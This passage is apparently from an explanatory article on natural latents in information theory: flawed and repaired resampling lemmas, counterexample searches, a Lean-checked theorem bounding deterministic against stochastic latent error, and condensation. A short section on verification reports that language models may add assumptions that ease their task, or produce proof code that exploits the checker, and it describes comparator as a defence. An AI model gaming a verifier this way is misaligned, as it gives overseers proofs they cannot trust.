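| 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 25 |

The error comes from the case X₁ = 0, Λ′ = 1. This combination was impossible for the original latent, since Λ was a copy of X₁, but resampling gives it a probability of δ/2. An observer who sees only X₁ = 0 considers Λ′ = 1 almost impossible, but one who also sees X₂ = 1 considers it as likely as not, so in that case X₂ adds about log₂(1/δ) bits about the latent. The lemma requires positive probabilities, but replacing the zeros with small enough positive numbers barely changes the errors.

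Resampling from X₁ instead would avoid the problem here. But if we add an independent second pair with the roles of X₁ and X₂ swapped, and include its X₂ in the latent, resampling from either observable fails.

None of this refutes the conjecture. In the example, Λ is already a function of X₁, so its deterministic errors are as small as its stochastic ones.

### The steps after resampling

Some of the later steps remain valid on their own. The argument that extends a redundancy bound to mediation is exact, so any correct general bound for resampling would cover both redundancy and mediation. The merging step is also correct for a latent that satisfies one redundancy condition exactly and minimises a positively weighted sum of its other two errors.

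A Pareto-optimal latent need not meet that last condition. Take the symmetric binary pair with q = 0.11, and let Λ be a copy of X₂ that is flipped with probability 0.08. Its redundancy through X₂ is exact, its mediation error is about 0.16 bits, and its remaining redundancy error is about 0.26 bits. If the merging step always worked, it would lead from Λ to a function of X₂ that is at least as good on every error. But the only functions of a single bit are copies and constants, and each has an error of 0.5 bits on either mediation or the remaining redundancy condition.

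The problem is the choice of weights. Letting the latent depend slightly on X₁ raises the zero error only to second order, while it can lower the others to first order. No finite weight on the zero error then makes the original latent the minimum. The weights on the other two errors have to be zero, which reduces the first-order condition to 0 = 0. So even a correct resampling lemma would not have completed the proof in this form. Wentworth had noticed a related limit in his own experiments, and told a reader that optimised latents often lacked the structure needed for merging and that the resampling step was therefore "load bearing".

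Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The translation theorems still hold, because none of them uses resampling. But without a valid proof of the conjecture, there is no assurance that theorems about deterministic latents also apply to every system with a stochastic one.

### Other ways to measure the error

Wentworth and Lorell soon proved a weaker inequality about resampling. Let P be the original distribution of the observables and the latent, and let T be the distribution after redrawing the latent given X₂ and then again given X₁. Then D(P‖T) is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors.

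In the two-bit example, D(P‖T) is about 1.7δ, within the limit of 2δ. But the redundancy error of Λ′ is D(S‖T), which averages over the resampled distribution instead of the original one. The case X₁ = 0, Λ′ = 1 has probability zero under P and δ/2 under S, so the inequality omits it, even though it makes the redundancy error large.

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a version of the lemma that does hold, with a different measure of error. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each of two distributions with their average:

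JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M), where M = (U + V)/2.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between U and V never exceeds one bit, since neither distribution can give any outcome more than twice the probability that their average, M, does. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, a property the failed proof needed.

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors through X₁ and X₂ on this measure, and let ε₃ be the mediation error. After resampling from X₁, the redundancy error through X₁ is zero, the one through X₂ is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². If all the original errors are ε, both bounds are 9ε, with the same factor of 9 as in the original lemma. In the two-bit example, with X₁ and X₂ swapped to match, the redundancy error after resampling is at most δ bits on this measure, however small δ is.

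The result is partial because it repairs resampling but not the merging step, and because the conjecture concerns Kullback–Leibler errors. The proofs of the translation theorems rely on the chain rule, which Kullback–Leibler errors obey but Jensen–Shannon errors do not. Lorell left open whether the whole theory should switch to a different error measure.

### Searches for a counterexample

Meanwhile Alfred and Jeremy tried to prove or refute the conjecture. They searched for how much larger the total error of the best deterministic latent could be than that of the best stochastic latent. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* has an early update on symmetric binary pairs with varying noise. The best deterministic latents their program found, including noisy ones, did no better than a copy or a constant, and their total error was at most about twice that of the best stochastic latent.

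The two totals become equal at q = 1/4, where the correlation between the bits is ½. A symbolic calculation showed that beyond that point, every small change to a constant latent increases its error. Normally distributed observables have the same threshold.

By January 2026 Alfred and Jeremy had nearly proved the conjecture for two bits that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best latents they found for q below 1/4 are a fair coin toss if the bits differ and usually equal the bits' common value if they match. They solved exactly for the probability of equaling the common value when the bits match, which is about 0.95 at q = 0.11. At that q, the stochastic total is 0.275 bits and the best deterministic latent's total is 0.5 bits. The ratio of the deterministic total to the stochastic one peaks there at 1.818. They proved that every small change to these latents increases the total,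 but to complete the proof they still had to show that no very different latent has a lower total.

For observables with three values each, they ran searches for tens of hours, and the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. A few came out higher, but only because the program had failed to find the best latent. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the searches missed cases at least as bad as one already known for two bits. A table for two bits is also a table for three-valued observables in which one value never occurs, so the worst ratio for three values must be at least as high as for two.

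The ratio may well be larger for larger tables. For two long batches of coin flips, using a third batch as the latent gives a stochastic total of about 0.62 bits, while using the rounded estimate of the bias gives a deterministic total of about 1.25 bits. Unless a better deterministic latent exists, the ratio is about 2.

One reader of the bounty announcement thought he might have a counterexample. It uses *exclusive or* (⊕), which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Let Y be a fair bit, and let A be a bit that equals 1 with probability 0.9. B copies A with probability 0.44 and is otherwise drawn independently with the same probabilities as A. The observables are X₁ = A ⊕ Y and X₂ = B ⊕ Y, and the latent is Y.

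The largest stochastic error of Y is about 0.091 bits. The reader tried seven deterministic candidates, including copies of the observables, and each had a largest error more than five times as big. Another reader then found that X₁ AND X₂ has a largest error about 2.5 times Y's, but said that other distributions of three bits still gave ratios above 5.

The example is the symmetric binary pair in another form. X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that differ exactly when A and B do, about 10% of the time. If they differ, Y is a fair coin toss, and if they match, Y is the opposite of their common value with probability 0.94. Apart from swapping 0 and 1, this is almost exactly the latent that Alfred and Jeremy found to be optimal. The ratio of total errors is only about 1.74. The higher figure comes from comparing largest errors, because Y's error is spread almost evenly over three conditions, while a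 copy's error is all in one. If the ratio of total errors were limited to 1.82, the ratio of largest errors could still be as high as 5.45.

Attempts at a general proof kept failing. In one, Alfred and Jeremy treated a noisy latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones, hoping to use the errors of the deterministic latents to set a lower bound on the error of the noisy one. The standard inequality for mixtures gives an upper bound instead, and the reversed inequalities they tried became useless as some probabilities approached zero. They still believed the conjecture, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

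## The theorem of August 2026

Language models produced a proof seven months later. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a theorem linking the two versions of the definition, with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that a computer can check. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any finite observables X₁ and X₂, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

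I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of Γ, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ. So whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, and its total error is at most C times as large. In the first version of the proof, C was 1771.

### The order of the choices

The constant C is the same for every distribution of the observables. If C could depend on the distribution, the theorem would follow from results that are decades old or nearly trivial. When an exact natural latent exists, the block label makes the left side of the inequality zero. When none exists, Csirmaz's argument shows that the total stochastic error of every latent stays above some positive bound, so a large enough C makes the inequality hold.

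But that floor can be as close to zero as we like. In the table where a small probability δ joins two blocks, it shrinks to zero along with δ. The older results leave open the possibility that the necessary C grows without limit across some series of distributions like this one, or across larger and larger tables, and the new theorem rules that out.

Γ is quantified next, before Λ, so the same function must work for every latent. The bounty required only a deterministic latent to match each stochastic one, which could depend on the stochastic one. For total errors, the two requirements are equivalent. A finite table has finitely many functions, up to relabelling, so one of them has the smallest total error. If any function's total error is within a factor of C of some latent's, the best function's is too.

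This shortcut works because the total is a single number. If we compared the three errors separately, one function might mediate better while another had smaller redundancy errors, and neither would be best.

The bounty also concerned the largest of the three errors instead of their sum. If each error of Λ is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each error of Γ is at most 3Cε. The original conjecture therefore follows with a factor of 3C. This factor was 5,313 at first, compared with the 9 that Wentworth and Lorell thought they had in 2025.

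One error in the sum can grow as another shrinks. For example, Λ might be an exact mediator while Γ leaves some dependence between the observables unexplained.

### A proof that nobody has written out

Lorell spent about a month trying ways to have language models write the argument in Lean. A Lean proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. Lorell published the code but no prose version, because he considered the argument too ugly to present.

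The kernel was useful because earlier arguments for this conjecture had seemed plausible but proved unreliable. It took two months for anyone to find the flaw in the 2025 proof. In 2026 another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable, which produced what looked like a similar result with a large constant. When asked to write it in Lean, the model found and repaired flaws dozens of times over another week. The researcher gave up, unable to tell how much of the argument was valid.

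A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. One reader of the announcement raised this worry, and another had seen language models add assumptions that made their task easier. The worry has an unusually good answer for this theorem, because the second reader had written a formal version of the conjecture, independently and without AI, before Lorell's announcement. With a little code to connect the two versions, Lorell's files prove that version too.

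The same reader then ran the proof through the tool comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, meaning that the code might exploit a bug or change how Lean interprets a statement. It recommends comparator as the gold standard for checking them. The user states the theorem in a trusted file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds the untrusted proof in an isolated environment and accepts it only if it proves the same theorem, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check.

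The Lean Language Reference lists several remaining assumptions. Lean's logic must be sound, comparator and its isolated environment must work, and the kernels used in the check must not all share a bug. Most importantly, the person who wrote the trusted statement must have written it correctly.

Kernels sometimes have bugs. People have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* describes a wager in which one side still expects that, within a year, an incorrect Lean "proof" will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

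It would be surprising if Lorell's theorem were that proof. Two people formalised the statement separately, and long numerical searches before the announcement had suggested that a constant of about 2 would suffice. A reader also had a team of language models look for exploits in the code, and they reported none. This is weaker evidence because, as someone replied, a model that reads another model's work may make the same kinds of mistakes.

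The check doesn't provide an explanation. A reader asked why such a simple statement should be so hard to prove, and suggested that mathematicians may lack a theory in which the proof would be short, or that the conjecture may not be quite the right one. Lorell had no answer but hoped that a simpler proof would reveal one.

### From 1771 to 96

Readers soon reduced the constant, again with the help of language models. One used Claude Fable to lower it to 698, and by late August 2026 it was 96.

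According to a review by Claude Opus 5 that a reader posted, the proof of the constant 698 relies on *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that any function of X₁ can have with any function of X₂. For the symmetric binary pair this is 1 − 2q, and its square is the factor by which noise weakened every latent in the corrupted-file example. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the proof from a clean copy and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the general theorem in the files still had the old constant, 1771, because 698 applied to an intermediate result.

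Numerical evidence had suggested a constant of about 1.838. Lorell had seen that number repeatedly in tests, and it is close to the peak that Alfred and Jeremy had found for two fair bits. A further Lean proof then raised the lower bound on the constant to 1.948, which means that for at least one distribution, the best function of the observables has at least 1.948 times the total error of some stochastic latent. So 1.838 can't be the right constant, and the numerical searches had missed the worst cases.

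The smallest valid C is therefore somewhere between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

A proof with a smaller constant may also provide the explanation that the first proof lacks. One reader argued that if the true value is 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on wasteful steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem. A proof that gives a constant close to the true value has much less room for such steps.

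### More than two observables

Another reader, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version of the theorem in Lean for any number of observables. The first draft covered only the weaker, all-but-one form of redundancy. A later version added the stronger form, where any single observable must suffice, and all the forms in between.

Here the constant depends on the number of observables, so the bound may be of little use for a gas with trillions of molecules. But the theorem for two observables holds for observables of any size, so if we group the molecules into two distant chunks, the same C applies however many molecules each chunk contains.

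### A stronger version that fails

The theorem allows Γ to be a worse mediator than Λ, as long as the total error stays within the limit. One of the readers who worked on the constant disliked this and wanted a Γ with mediation error no larger than Λ's and redundancy errors at most some constant times Λ's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another reader posted.

For the symmetric binary pair, let Λ depend on an independent coin that lands heads with probability p. Λ is a copy of X₁ if the coin lands heads and a blank otherwise. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* used the same device to scale errors down.

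The blank tells an observer nothing about the observables, so when it occurs they keep all their dependence. When Λ is a copy of X₁, no dependence remains. The mediation error is the average of the two cases:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = (1 − p) × I(X₁;X₂).

An observer who sees X₁ learns nothing more about Λ from X₂, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0. An observer who sees X₂ learns more about Λ from X₁ only if the coin landed heads. In that case X₁ adds H(X₁|X₂) = h(q) bits, so I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = p × h(q).

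A function of the observables that mediates at least as well as Λ can't be constant when p is above zero, because a constant function leaves the full I(X₁;X₂). By the argument about the ring of four cells, the redundancy errors of any other function add up to at least h(q), which is 1/p times the redundancy error of Λ. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed multiple of Λ's redundancy error bounds this sum in every case.

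With q = 0.11 and p = 0.01, the errors in bits are as follows.

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A copy of X₁ with probability 0.01, otherwise a blank | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

The constant fails the test by only 0.005 bits of mediation error, and the next best function has a hundred times the redundancy error of Λ.

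The difference arises because a stochastic latent can be defined by choosing between two strategies at random and recording the choice. Its errors can then be any weighted average of the two strategies' errors. For a function of the observables, the only available randomness is in the observables themselves. If part of X₁ determined the choice, an observer who saw only X₂ might not know which strategy was chosen, and that would add to the redundancy errors.

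Mixing of this kind doesn't affect the theorem, because the average of two totals is never below the smaller one. The difficult cases are noisy latents that no recorded coin toss separates into functions, such as the lost original of two noisy copies.

We might try to repair the stronger version by allowing Γ to leave up to η bits more dependence than Λ does. In this example, a constant is then acceptable if p × I(X₁;X₂) is at most η, and otherwise 1/p is less than I(X₁;X₂)/η. So the ratio of redundancy errors no longer grows without limit as p shrinks.

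Alternatively, we could allow Γ up to K times the mediation error of Λ, for some K above 1. The example does not rule this out either, since the ratio of redundancy errors there is now at most K/(K − 1). But it fails for Carol's coin. Let the observables be the numbers of heads in two batches of n flips, and let Λ be the bias. The bias has zero mediation error, so Γ must also have zero mediation error.

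This requires each value of Γ to fix at least one of the head counts exactly. More heads in one batch always make more heads in the other relatively more likely, so any two rows and two columns of the probability table have unequal diagonal products. If a value of Γ left two possibilities open for each count, the counts would therefore still be dependent given that value.

Given one count, the other has about ½ log₂ n bits of uncertainty, ignoring small constants. Together the counts have about 1.5 log₂ n bits, so Γ must contain about log₂ n of those bits. The counts share only about ½ log₂ n bits, and anything an exact mediator contains beyond the shared information is redundancy error. Γ therefore has a redundancy error of at least about ½ log₂ n bits. This error grows without limit as n increases, while the redundancy errors of the bias always add up to about 1 bit. With 1,000 flips per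 batch, a copy of one head count has a redundancy error of 6.1 bits.

Claude Opus 5 also proposed multiplying the mediation error by a weight w on both sides of the theorem. For any fixed w, the weighted version follows from Lorell's result, with constant C × w if w > 1 and C/w if w < 1. The coin example shows that no single constant works for all weights, since a very large w forces Γ to be an exact mediator again.

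### What follows for latents with noise

The theorem compares errors, but it also implies a close relation between Λ and Γ themselves. Let s be the total stochastic error of Λ. We can apply the two translation bounds from the beginning, first with Λ as the mediator and then with Γ:

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂)

I(Λ;X₁,X₂|Γ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)

The second bound requires that Λ and Γ be related only through the observables. This is automatic here, because Γ is a function of them. Between them, the right sides contain each error of Λ once and each error of Γ once, so they add up to at most s + Cs. Therefore

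H(Γ|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁,X₂|Γ) ≤ (C + 1) × s.

If s is small enough, Λ determines Γ almost without error and gives almost no information about the observables beyond what Γ gives. Every good stochastic natural latent is therefore roughly a deterministic one with noise added, as in the exact case.

This solves the problem of Alice's appended coin tosses, at least in principle. Bob can't compute her whole latent from his own model, but he can compute Γ. If his latent has a mediation error of m, it leaves at most m + Cs bits of uncertainty about Γ. Alice can compute Γ from her own latent too, so she can keep the part that translates and discard the rest.

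They still have to find Γ. They agree on the distribution of the observables, and Γ depends only on that distribution, so each could search every function for the one with the smallest total error. If functions that differ only in how their outputs are labelled count as one, there are 21,147 to try for two observables with three values each, and more than 10 billion with four values each. Lorell would like a constructive proof, which would show how to build Γ directly.

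A construction is most clearly needed for the test that looks for three measured variables, each of which mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposed taking such triples and computing the deterministic constraint between them. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function of any two of the variables exists, within the limits of the constant. Anyone can guess this function for the foggy mirror and the goose pimples, but guessing it may be harder for three variables in a large dataset.

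The theorem can also be used to show that no good latent exists. If every function of the observables has a total error of at least D, then every latent has a total stochastic error of at least D/C. Alfred and Jeremy had looked for a lower bound like this, hoping to derive a contradiction from the assumption that all three stochastic errors were small. Their proposed bound failed because it used only the trivial latents rather than every function of the observables.

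In the block with a hole, three of the four pairs are equally likely and the fourth never occurs. A constant has an error of 0.25 bits, and any other function has at least 0.67. With C = 96, the theorem therefore implies that every latent has a total stochastic error of at least 0.0026 bits. Csirmaz's expression gives a bound about seven times higher. With C = 2, the theorem would give 0.126 bits, a much better bound than the one from Csirmaz's expression.

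### When the bound is informative

A trivial latent is already a function of the observables, so the theorem adds something only if it promises a smaller error than the best trivial latent has. That requires

C × s < min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)].

With C = 96, the theorem improves on the trivial bound only if the stochastic error is below about 1% of that bound. Suppose the observables share 5 bits and each has at least 5 bits that the other lacks, so the trivial bound is 5 bits. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits then guarantees a function with an error of at most 0.96 bits. If the total error is 0.1 bits, the guarantee is only 9.6 bits, which is worse than the 5 bits achieved by a constant.

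No value of C would make the theorem informative for a single symmetric binary pair, because the best functions there are the trivial latents themselves. The theorem is also uninformative for Carol's coin, even though a better function exists. With 1,000 flips per batch, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so C = 96 gives a limit of 96 bits. The batches share only 3.9 bits, so the error of a constant is already far below that limit. A direct calculation, rather than the theorem, shows that the rounded estimate of the bias is a good function, with an error of about 1.25 bits.

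For some questions the size of C doesn't matter. If the stochastic error shrinks to zero over a series of larger and larger systems, the error of the best function also shrinks to zero, whether C is 2 or 1771. This applies to latents with discrete values that each observable reveals more and more clearly, such as the label of one of thirty-two coins as the batches get longer.

It doesn't cover continuous quantities like the exact bias or the temperature of a gas, whose stochastic errors level off instead of shrinking. For these, the constant C determines how much data the theorem needs to be informative. For two long batches of coin flips, the stochastic latent with the lowest total error found is a third batch, at 0.62 bits. The information the two batches share grows by only half a bit each time the number of flips doubles. The theorem would therefore become informative at about 4 × 10³⁶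 flips per batch with C = 96, and at a few hundred with C = 5.

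## What can still be shared where no natural latent exists

Every mediator determines every redund, whether or not a natural latent exists. If Alice can work out a fact from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, Bob can work it out from any exact mediator he uses, even if the fact explains only part of the dependence between the observables.

For example, the bishop's squares before and after a random move have no exact natural latent, but each reveals the colour the bishop stands on. If every starting square is equally likely, the two squares share about 2.9 bits of information, and the colour accounts for one bit. Any latent that fully explains how the squares are related is guaranteed to determine the colour, but not the other 1.9 bits.

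The guarantee is also trivial if a table has no zeros, as for a symmetric binary pair with q strictly between 0 and 1/2, because the only exact redund is then a constant.

Approximate redunds such as Carol's median recover something in these cases. For the binary pair, we can treat a copy of X₁ as a redund with errors of 0 and H(X₁|X₂). The inequality then gives, for every exact mediator Λ,

H(X₁|Λ) ≤ H(X₁|X₂).

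Any mediator therefore carries at least as much information about X₁ as X₂ does, which is half a bit at q = 0.11. But two agents' latents can both satisfy this bound and still be quite different.

### Between redunds and mediators

The largest exact redund is the common part J, which always exists. Daniel C's *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that we can find it by choosing a redund with the highest entropy. Let Z be such a redund and Y any other redund. The pair (Z, Y) is also a redund, because each observable determines both parts. Its entropy is H(Z) + H(Y|Z), which can't exceed H(Z), so H(Y|Z) = 0 and Z determines Y.

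Mediators don't combine in this way. Some exact mediator has the lowest entropy, but the other mediators need not each determine it. Daniel C proves that they do determine it, up to small errors, if some mediator is a function of each of the others. As we saw at the start, such a mediator would be natural.

Without that assumption, Alice and Bob could both compress their latents as far as possible and still end up with different ones, as the symmetric binary pair shows. At q = 0.11, let Λ equal 1 in 98.5% of the cases where both bits are 1, and 0 in every other case. This Λ is an exact mediator with an entropy of 0.989 bits, slightly less than a copy of X₁. No exact mediator has a lower entropy, because no value of an exact mediator can have a probability above 1/(2(1−q)), or about 0.56. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 gives another mediator with the same entropy, and each leaves about 0.43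 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Every mediator determines J. If the lowest-entropy mediator has the same entropy as J, it therefore contains the same information as J, which makes it a redund as well as a mediator, and so an exact natural latent. Otherwise, every mediator has more entropy than J. For a file of 1,000 random bits and a copy with 11% of its bits flipped, the largest exact redund has zero bits, and every exact mediator has at least about 860. The files share 500 bits, which is between those limits.

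Daniel C also describes the trade-off inside the gap. For a function Γ of the observables, let M = I(X₁;Γ) + I(X₂;Γ). Then

- mediation error = I(X₁;X₂) + H(Γ) − M
- sum of the redundancy errors = 2H(Γ) − M

Among functions with the same entropy, the one with the largest M is therefore best on both measures. Below the entropy of J, we can add detail that both observables reveal, which reduces the mediation error without making the latent harder to read from either observable. Above the entropy of the smallest mediator, extra detail only makes the latent harder to read from one observable. Between these entropies, reducing one error generally increases the other. This is a little idealised, since a finite table has only finitely many functions and may have none at a given entropy.

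### The maximal-redund conjecture

Since the common part J is so sensitive to zero probabilities, an approximate version would be more useful. In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that one always exists, even for distributions with no natural latent. Their post *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered $500 for a proof, and another $500 if the result settled their conjecture about stochastic and deterministic natural latents.

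In symbols, they wanted a small constant c, such as 2 or 3, that works for every pair of observables and every ε. For each case there should be a latent Ω with three properties:

- I(Ω;X₂|X₁) ≤ cε and I(Ω;X₁|X₂) ≤ cε, so Ω is approximately redundant
- I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Ω) ≤ cε for every latent Λ′ whose stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε, so Ω contains nearly everything that any such latent says about the observables
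- H(Ω|X₁,X₂) ≤ cε, so Ω contains almost no noise

When ε = 0, the common part satisfies all three conditions. In the approximate case, a copy of X₂ always satisfies the second condition, because I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|X₂) equals I(Λ′;X₁|X₂), one of the redundancy errors of Λ′. It also satisfies the third. It is hard to keep the information in the approximate redunds without also keeping detail found in only one observable.

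A reader of *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* suggested that this is sometimes impossible. The reader called shared information "toxic" if no latent can contain it without also containing information private to one observable. The proposed example is a file and its corrupted copy, modeled as n independent symmetric binary pairs. A copy of any one bit of X₁ has redundancy errors of 0 and h(q), so it qualifies when ε = h(q). Ω must therefore contain most of the information in every bit, including some private detail from each. Its redundancy errors should then grow with n, while ε stays fixed.

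The reader had not proved that Ω could not somehow avoid the private detail, and expected a proof to be annoying. But the step follows from facts used earlier. Write X₁ⱼ and X₂ⱼ for the bits of the j-th pair. Because the pairs are independent, the chain rule gives

I(Ω;X₁|X₂) ≥ Σⱼ I(Ω;X₁ⱼ|X₂ⱼ),

and the same holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged. If both errors were zero for some pair, the double Markov property would make Ω independent of that pair, since all four of its outcomes are possible. That would leave a full bit of uncertainty about X₁ⱼ. But the second condition allows at most c × h(q) bits, which is below 1 when q is small. Each pair must therefore add a positive amount of redundancy error, and since the set of achievable errors is closed, that amount stays above some fixed minimum. The total grows in proportion to n.

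This disproves the conjecture for every constant c, along with any other bound that depends only on ε and goes to zero with it. Replacing the stochastic redundancy errors of Ω with deterministic ones doesn't change this.

Grisha Pochuev claimed a different counterexample in a 2026 preprint. X₁ is a string of n random bits. X₂ is the same string with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise a blank. A copy of any single bit then has a redundancy error of δ. According to Pochuev's summary in the bounty thread, Ω must contain information about all n bits even when X₂ is blank, which produces an error of order nδ. This would rule out every fixed pair of constants for the first two conditions, with or without the third. No one, including Wentworth and Lorell, has replied in the thread to accept or dispute the claim, so it remains unconfirmed.

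The error can be smaller than that. After an erasure, a copy of X₂ contains no information about the string, and its only redundancy error is h(δ), regardless of the string's length. h(δ) is about 11 times δ when δ = 0.001 and about 21 times δ when δ = 0.000001.

The construction still seems to rule out fixed constants. If Ω has redundancy errors of at most cδ, it can contain at most c bits about an erased string. So after an erasure, Ω is little better than a guess for most bits of a long string, although without an erasure it must nearly always reveal each bit. Someone who knows X₁ can see when Ω is wrong about a bit, which is strong evidence of an erasure. Ω therefore reveals roughly (δ/2) × log₂(1/δ) bits about X₂ beyond what X₁ does, which exceeds the allowed cδ once δ is small enough.

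These examples don't affect the August 2026 theorem, which applies to the best function of the observables whether or not it contains every approximate redund. But they remove a possible fallback for Alice and Bob. If q is small, any exact mediator that Bob uses determines each bit of Alice's file almost without error. The small errors add up across the file, though, and no approximately redundant latent contains all the bits.

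The reader who proposed the independent pairs suggested instead measuring purity, the share of a latent's entropy that the observables have in common. A copy of X₁ at q = 0.11 would then score one half, regardless of the file's length. The reader also guessed that the conjecture might hold for variables with a sparse hierarchical structure.

### Latents that need several observables

With three or more observables, a latent can fail the strong form of redundancy and still translate. Suppose someone tosses three coins, U, V and W, and writes two results on each of three cards:

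- X₁ = (U, V)
- X₂ = (V, W)
- X₃ = (W, U)

No result appears on all three cards, so a latent that each card determines by itself must be constant. But any two cards reveal all three results, so the latent (U, V, W) meets the weaker condition that the observables still determine it after we remove any one of them. It is also a mediator, because it fixes the contents of every card.

Weak redundancy is enough for uniqueness. Suppose Λ makes all the observables independent of one another, and Λ′ is an exact redund in the weak sense. Fix a value of Λ and change the observables one at a time. No single change can alter Λ′, because the other observables already determine it. Independence means that such changes connect every combination still possible, so Λ determines Λ′. For an approximate weak redund and an exact mediator, the same reasoning gives

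H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ Σᵢ H(Λ′|X₋ᵢ),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the observables except Xᵢ. The sum has one term for each observable, so small errors can add up in a large system.

The argument about Bob's possible choices also applies to three or more observables. Any group of n − 1 observables is an exact mediator for all n, because only one observable remains uncertain once Bob knows the group. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of every latent Bob might use, each such group must determine her latent. The weak condition is therefore exactly what guaranteed translation requires. This holds only if Bob's latent explains the dependence among all the observables. A latent that explains only the dependence between the first two cards need not contain U or W.

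We can also choose which groups of observables must each determine the latent. An exact mediator determines every latent that meets this requirement, as long as no observable belongs to all the chosen groups. If X₁ belonged to every group, a copy of X₁ would qualify, but a mediator need not contain all of X₁. Smaller groups let us determine the latent from less of the system, but fewer latents qualify.

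### Condensation

We could keep the three coins separate and record which cards each one affects, instead of treating them as one latent. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) develops this idea. Each set A of observables has its own latent, Y_A, although most of these may be constant. In the card example, V belongs to cards 1 and 2, W to cards 2 and 3, and U to cards 1 and 3. Each observable must be an exact function of the latents whose sets include it.

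*Condensation*, Abram Demski's review of the paper, contrasts this with Shannon's information theory, which concerns how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded. Eisenstat's *conditioned score* measures the cost of describing any group of observables. For a group G, it is the sum of

H(Y_A | all Y_B for which B strictly contains A)

over every set A that overlaps G. The sum is never below H(X_G), the joint entropy of the group, because the latents in it determine every observable in G. A condensation is good if the score is close to this minimum for every group at once.

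The separate coins achieve the minimum exactly. One card has 2 bits of entropy and depends on two coins, and two or three cards together have 3 bits and depend on all three coins. If we combine the coins into one latent for all three cards, describing a single card takes 3 bits instead of 2.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, a post from March 2026, gives a less tidy example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, in two groups of two, and all the clusters have roughly the same shape. A model that predicts each point from the previous ones scores perfectly on the first few points but badly on most other sets. A neural network that generates all the points from a single random vector scores well only on the complete set. A model with separate latents for the shape, the group centres and the cluster centres does much better on most sets, though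 not perfectly, because a single point reveals its cluster's centre only roughly.

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect, meaning that every score is at its minimum, exactly when two conditions hold. First, any one observable in A determines Y_A and every latent whose set contains A. Second, the latents form a network in which each latent depends directly only on latents with larger sets.

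Any two perfect condensations then correspond, though not always latent by latent. Suppose a fair bit T appears on three cards and another, independent fair bit D appears only on the first two. Alice stores T for all three cards and D for the first two. Bob also stores T for all three, but for the first two he stores D ⊕ T, which is 1 when D and T differ. Both condensations are perfect. Bob's lower latent, D ⊕ T, alone gives no information about D, but each person's pair of latents determines the other's. By the theorem, this holds in general. For every set A, Alice's Y_A and all the latents above it together determine Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

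This follows from repeatedly applying the fact that mediators determine redunds. Every observable in A determines Alice's bundle. In Bob's perfect condensation, the latents that belong to both X₁ and X₂ mediate between those two observables, so they determine anything that X₁ and X₂ each determine, including Alice's bundle. If A also includes X₃, the latents that belong to all three observables mediate between the latents shared by X₁ and X₂ and those that belong to X₃, so they determine Alice's bundle too. Repeating this step for the rest of A shows that Bob's bundle for A determines Alice's.

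Natural latents are a special case of condensation. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows how to turn a deterministic natural latent Λ into a condensation by assigning Λ to all the observables and giving each observable a latent of its own. If each error of Λ is at most ε, every score is within 2ε of its minimum. Conversely, all the latents in a condensation that belong to more than one observable together form an approximate natural latent in the weak sense. For the three cards, these latents are U, V and W.

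### Condensations also have to exist

With only two observables, condensation has the same existence problem as deterministic natural latents. Let Λ be the latent that belongs to both observables. The score for X₁ alone exceeds its minimum by at least H(Λ|X₁), the score for X₂ alone by at least H(Λ|X₂), and the score for the pair by at least I(X₁;X₂|Λ). So a good condensation always contains a good deterministic natural latent. The corrupted file and the random point on a random line have no good condensation and no good deterministic natural latent.

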